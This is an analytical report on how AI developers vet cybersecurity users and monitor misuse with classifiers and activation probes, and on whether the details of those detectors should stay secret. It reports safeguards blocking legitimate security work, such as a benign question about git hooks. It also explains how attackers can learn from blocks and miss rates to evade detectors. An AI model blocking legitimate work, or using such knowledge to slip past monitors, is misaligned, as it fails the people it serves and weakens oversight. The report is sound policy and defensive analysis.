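Background checks are Anthropic's main safeguard against dishonest employees in the upper tiers. They reveal any criminal record, but not what an employee plans to do. EFS can catch some insiders by alerting their employer, which knows its staff and contracts much better than Anthropic does. It works badly if the insider handles the alerts, and worse if the whole firm is dishonest. Anthropic would still get its own alert, but it couldn't read the conversations to check the firm's explanation.

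Honest firms can also exceed their authorization. A tester with permission to attack one subsidiary of a company might follow a network connection into another. OpenAI's policy treats work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Enforcing either rule depends on someone noticing the violation, but the conversation may not show what the tester is permitted to attack.

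A developer could ask for the permitted targets before each test and compare them with the systems an agent contacts. Neither company's public requirements include this. Anthropic requires limits on outgoing connections, which might have a similar effect, but the organisation sets those limits itself.

### What customers have to disclose

Vetting and monitoring both require customers to give up some privacy. An independent researcher has to hand over identity documents, and a company's stored conversations may contain legal advice, source code or details of unfixed flaws.

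Anthropic replies that Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and that contracts allow its fraud prevention partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. The contracts restrict how the data is used, but they don't prevent a breach at Persona. For retained conversations, Anthropic blocks staff access by default, limits reviews to a small group and records each review in a log that reviewers can't alter. It deletes these conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

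EFS offers customers more protection but removes Anthropic's reviewers. That is a loss for the Cyber Verification Program, which requires human review by default because its members face fewer blocks. Once EFS becomes generally available, eligible members will be able to use it, and their own staff may then be the only people who can judge a flagged exploit session.

OpenAI is testing a stricter form of privacy, which Metz describes as private inference. It would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its model processes them. A probe might suit such a system well, because it could run inside the protected environment and release only a score. The customer would have to trust that the score reveals nothing else, and OpenAI would have no text to check whether an alarm was false.

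### Researchers and small firms

A freelance penetration tester may do the same work as a large firm's red team and still be unable to get the same access. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't list exploit development. If she registers a company, it can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit or one of the other accepted credentials. Otherwise the company must be at least a year old, provide evidence of recent client work and employ two certified testers, which rules out a one-person firm.

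An organisation's location and customers can also affect its access. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert an organisation's access or compel it to hand that access over, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and a defender in an excluded country can't change that by sending better evidence.

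Anthropic replies that everyday secure development needs no approval, and that Defense Access is open to individuals, with a decision expected in two days. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a higher one, and those who are rejected can reapply after seven days. This answer is reasonable for a malware analyst or an open-source maintainer, but it helps the freelance tester much less, because she needs exploits to do her job.

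Vetting also produces errors. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users after correcting a technical error in its verification process, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or say which check failed, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct.

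## Why developers keep detection details secret

A user whose request sets off a cyber classifier may get no more explanation than an applicant who fails OpenAI's verification. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that git, a version-control program, runs automatically. The resulting error message cited "violative cyber content" and linked to the form for Anthropic's verification programme, with no hint of what had triggered it. Attackers sometimes hide commands in git hooks, so the subject alone may have triggered the restriction.

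Anthropic could write a more informative message, but intruders would read it too.

### What Google and Anthropic have published

Some details would help an attacker much more than others. The existence of probes reveals only that the developer may be monitoring use, and a list of harm categories reveals what the developer is looking for. The architecture and the choice of layers give a rough idea of which patterns a probe can detect. The training data would show which kinds of attack the probe was not trained on. The weights and the threshold together determine exactly which texts the system flags, and the response rules set out the consequences of being flagged.

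| Detail | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of cyber probes | Public, but not which Gemini versions have them | Public, with model names |
| Architecture | Formulas and training settings for the research probes, but not the production design | Two-stage design, with formulas only for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) system |
| Harm categories | "Cyber misuse", with a few sample prompts | Several categories, with examples |
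| Training data | Descriptions and counts, but not the texts | A general description |
| Layers | One layer, halfway through the research model | All layers in the CBRN system, no information for cyber |
| Weights | Secret | Secret |
| Thresholds | The study's rule for choosing them, but no production values | Secret for cyber |
| Response to a flag | No information | What the system blocks and when another model takes over, but not how many flags lead to a ban |

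Google has been more open about its methods. Kramár and colleagues present their work as a case study for other developers who want to deploy probes, and they publish enough detail to rebuild their designs, including pseudocode for the best one AlphaEvolve found. They withhold the instructions Gemini uses to judge requests, as well as the prompts that generated their rewritten attacks, whose success rate AlphaEvolve had raised from 20% to 26%.

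Anthropic has been more open about its rules than about its detection methods. A July 2026 version of its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives mass data theft and ransomware development as examples of what the safeguards block by default. Carlini and colleagues announced the probes without giving layers or thresholds. Customers need to know the rules to follow them, but few could use a layer number.

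Publishing a probe's weights alone would not help attackers or honest researchers very much, because nobody can compute a score without the model's activations. Someone who stole the whole model could get the activations, but could also run the model without the probe.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

Neither company appears to have explained why it withholds the remaining details of its cyber probes. The closest thing to an explanation is the redaction policy in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it removed text from the public version if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

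That document covers harm the model might cause through its own actions and explicitly excludes intentional misuse by people. Applying its reasons to cyber probes is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one for the first reason, since the purpose of these probes is to stop misuse.

Commercial competition is a less convincing reason for secrecy. Google has already published good probe designs, and a competitor couldn't use Anthropic's probe weights on a different model. Training data would be more valuable to a competitor, because hiring security experts is expensive and collecting real jailbreaks takes time.

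Anthropic has also withheld evidence for reasons unrelated to misuse. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it argues that human research, not help from AI, caused the model's jump in ability. Anthropic says its interviews with the researchers are its most direct evidence for this, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are "research-sensitive". External reviewers got more detail, but readers have to trust either Anthropic or the reviewers.

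Google doesn't say why it keeps its attack prompts private, but the obvious reason is that people could use them. Privacy is probably another reason not to release its training texts, which include user traffic, even though Google removed personal information from them.

### Why knowledge of a detector helps an attacker

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of short, undisguised attacks, so an attacker who picked one at random would get past it about one time in twelve. An attacker who knew which requests it misses could send only those and get past it every time. The published error rate is an average over a fixed set of requests, so it is a poor guide to how often the probe would miss requests chosen to evade it.

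Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could bypass most existing guardrails. Secrecy means attackers need more time and money to find the weaknesses, though it doesn't remove them.

### Visible blocks and silent flags

An attacker can also learn about a detector from how it responds. A block confirms that a request scored above the threshold, and an ordinary answer suggests that it didn't. The message Helton received also revealed that a cyber rule was responsible.

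With a silent flag, the user gets the same answer whether or not the system has flagged the request. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview this way. An attacker learns much less about the detector, but still receives the answer.

Suppose an attacker sends ten harmful requests a day and the developer's staff take two days to ban a flagged account. With silent flags, the attacker gets 20 answers before the ban. If the system blocks 90% of the requests as they arrive, the attacker gets two answers in the same period. Even if the attacker learns enough from the blocks to cut that rate in half, to 45%, only 11 answers get through.

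Blocking does better in this example, but it loses its advantage if nobody also bans the account, because at 5.5 answers a day the attacker would pass 20 on the fourth day. But a single working exploit may be all an intruder needs, and a ban two days later would then come too late. Silent flags make most sense when each answer is only a small step towards an attack, or when the developer has already checked the users.

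A developer can combine the two by silently flagging a request and acting against the account later. The delay makes it hard for the attacker to tell which request triggered the action. Valve, a games company, delays its bans for cheating in online games, which makes it harder for makers of cheating software to find out how it was detected.

A developer could also give flagged users deliberately poor answers without telling them. This would hide the detection and withhold the help, but a false alarm could do serious damage, for instance if an administrator installed a faulty patch, believing it was the model's best answer. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when a weaker model takes over, which gives attackers some information but lets honest users judge how far to trust the answer.

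Silent flags also disadvantage honest users, who can't dispute a flag they don't know about. They may find out only when they lose their accounts. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its reasons for bans.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against this kind of secrecy comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. In modern terms, everything about the system can be public except the key, which is a short secret. Users can easily replace a leaked key, but if the security depends on a secret design, a leak means they have to design a new system.

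Openness also lets outsiders look for mistakes. The US government chose its current encryption standard, AES, through a public competition in which cryptographers tried to break one another's designs. Engineers trust AES largely because years of attempts to break it have failed.

AI developers also face the risk of leaks. Anthropic makes the redacted parts of its sabotage report available to its technical employees generally, an internal review team and some outsiders. If it shares the details of its probes as widely, a determined attacker could try to get them from many people.

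However, no part of a probe works quite like a key. The weights come closest, since they are secret numbers that nobody could guess. But a good cipher stays secure even when attackers can have messages of their choice encrypted and study the results. With a probe, attackers can learn a little about its decisions whenever the system visibly blocks or answers a request.

Replacing a leaked probe's weights restores less secrecy than replacing a leaked cryptographic key, because a linear probe retrained on the same texts ends up with nearly the same weights. A more complex probe may end up with different weights but will probably still make many of the same mistakes. To get a substantially different detector, the developer needs new data or a new design.

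A probe also makes errors when nobody is trying to fool it, whereas cryptographers would reject a cipher like AES if it left 8% of messages unencrypted. Publishing a probe's full details would expose weaknesses that its developer may know about but be unable to fix.

The principle is still a useful standard for testing. A developer can show testers the design, training data and scores, then measure how much protection remains. Anthropic does not report giving the probe's scores or design to the automated attacker it used against Opus 5. The attacker's low success rate is therefore evidence of how well the system works while those details are secret, but it doesn't show how well the system would work after a leak.

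### Spam and fraud detection

Email providers face a similar problem, and different parts of their defences need different amounts of secrecy. SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, has public code, rules and default scores, so spammers can test their messages against it. But each mail server can also train the filter on its own mail, and spammers can't inspect the result.

Google keeps Gmail's spam models private but publishes requirements for companies that send mail in bulk, including a limit on how many recipients may report their messages as spam. Honest senders therefore don't need to see the classifier to learn how to avoid being mistaken for spammers. Anthropic's harm categories help security professionals in a similar way, but not those whose legitimate work falls into a blocked category.

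Part of email also follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Mail servers sign messages using a public method and a secret key, so the recipient can check which domain sent them. Account verification is the equivalent for cyber misuse. The login requirements can be public because the security depends on each user's credentials. A developer that relies more on verified accounts and less on guessing from the text can keep fewer details secret.

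Banks also keep their fraud rules secret, but they can correct mistakes more easily. If a bank stops a card payment, it can ask the cardholder whether the payment is genuine. A language model's user can't settle whether a security test is allowed as simply, because permission has to come from the owner of the system being tested. For more serious suspicions, US banks file a suspicious activity report with the government. This is something like a silent flag, because the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report.

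### Who benefits from disclosure

Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to reconcile Kerckhoffs's principle with military secrecy in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. The case for publishing is strong when disclosure mainly helps defenders, as with much open-source software, but secrecy is better when it mainly helps attackers, as with the route of a troop ship. If disclosure would help both a great deal, the holder can share the information with selected people.

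Swire did not write about activation probes, but his comparison suggests a way to sort their details:

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Publish: harm categories, general architecture, overall false positive rates | Share selectively: training data, examples of missed attacks |
| **Little help to defenders** | Little at stake: layer numbers, weights without activations | Keep secret: the probe's score for each request |

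"Defenders" here includes other AI developers, who can copy a good design, and security professionals, who need to know what work they can do. Training data is a difficult case because an outside expert who saw it might notice that it contains no harmless requests like the administrator's patch test, but an attacker might notice which techniques are missing.

Swire also explains why secrecy usually protects computer systems less well than physical ones. A covered pit may trap the first intruder, but not the next one if the first escapes and warns others. A secret defence loses its value faster when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It lasts longer if the defender keeps changing it.

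Public language models are vulnerable in all of these ways. Participants in one of Anthropic's bounty programmes made about 198,000 attempts, and people trade jailbreaks online. Anthropic can retrain its classifiers, as it did after Amazon's bypass, so secrecy may still give it enough time to respond. Swire treats surveillance as an exception, because people who don't know they are being watched learn little from it. By that reasoning, developers have more reason to keep a probe's details secret if it monitors silently than if it visibly blocks requests.

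### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't measure a secret probe's errors properly. They can send harmless questions and count the blocks, but they can't count flags that users never see or tell which stage of a cascade made a mistake. Anthropic has published a detection rate for Fable 5's safeguards but no comparable rate of false alarms on legitimate security work, and a security company deciding which model to buy needs both.

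Redacting commercially sensitive text adds to this problem, because poor results are commercially sensitive too. A developer that decides for itself what the public would gain from seeing a figure has a conflict of interest when the figure is bad. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate, which is a useful check as long as the reviewers can publish their objections.

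Vague error messages are probably harder on defenders than on attackers. Someone with an innocent question may try once and give up, while an attacker has a reason to keep experimenting. Knowing which published category caused the block would help an honest user choose an access tier. It would also save an attacker some work, but the attacker already knows the request's purpose and could often guess the category.

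### Appeals and confidential testing

An appeal can correct a mistake without revealing how the detector works. In an email reproduced by Fintable, Anthropic tells a member of its verification programme to check that the organisation ID is correct and that the work falls within the approved scope. If so, the member can send details through a form for false positives, and Anthropic's staff will review the block. Anthropic has a separate form for suspended accounts, which users can reach only while logged in.

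Both processes give Anthropic examples for improving its classifiers, but they are slow for someone in the middle of an incident. Publishing the number of appeals and the share that succeed would give outsiders some evidence about mistakes but, as with complaints, not a false positive rate.

Government institutes can examine details that would be unsafe to publish. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber and other risks before release. When US officials later tested Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reported their verdict to the public, but no rate was published that could be compared with other models. Confidential testing is more informative when the institute chooses its own measurements and publishes its own conclusions.

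An independent auditor could fill part of the gap with a fairly small study. It would collect requests from verified security professionals, run them through the production system and publish only the share that the system blocked. To estimate a rate of about 7% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need:

n = 1.96² × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.02² ≈ 625 requests

That is about four times the number of short hard negatives in Google's test set. The auditor should keep the requests private so that the developer can't train on them. The auditor should also take them from many users, because requests from one person resemble each other.

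An attacker can learn almost nothing from a single overall rate about which requests will get through. Separate rates for penetration testing, malware analysis and incident response would be more useful to defenders and still reveal little. Detailed miss rates are riskier because they show where detection is weak, yet Google published the 42% miss rate of its selected research probe on rewritten attacks. It evidently thought that the result would help other developers more than attackers, or that its production system was different enough for the result not to matter.

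### What the law allows developers to redact

California's *SB 53* (September 2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the original text for five years.

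SB 53's grounds for withholding information are broader than Anthropic's own policy in one respect, because the law lets a developer protect a trade secret without weighing it against the public benefit of disclosure. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its five-year retention rule preserves evidence that could expose such statements.

The law covers only some of the misuse that cyber probes are meant to detect. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore excludes attacks in which a person gets an exploit from a model and runs it themselves.

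SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but it doesn't set a standard for these assessments or require an audit of classifiers. The law creates a confidential channel to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts those submissions from public records requests. The regular submissions cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so they won't normally include error rates for customers' requests. From 2027, the office will also publish anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents, but wrongly blocked requests don't count as such incidents.

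Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess the risk of cyber offence, including large attacks that a model helps people to carry out. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where these are necessary to assess or reduce such risks. They can leave out anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the EU's AI Office gets the documents without those cuts.

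EU regulators may therefore be able to ask about a cyber probe's weaknesses when the public can't. Neither the code nor the Californian law specifically requires developers to report how often their safeguards block legitimate security work.
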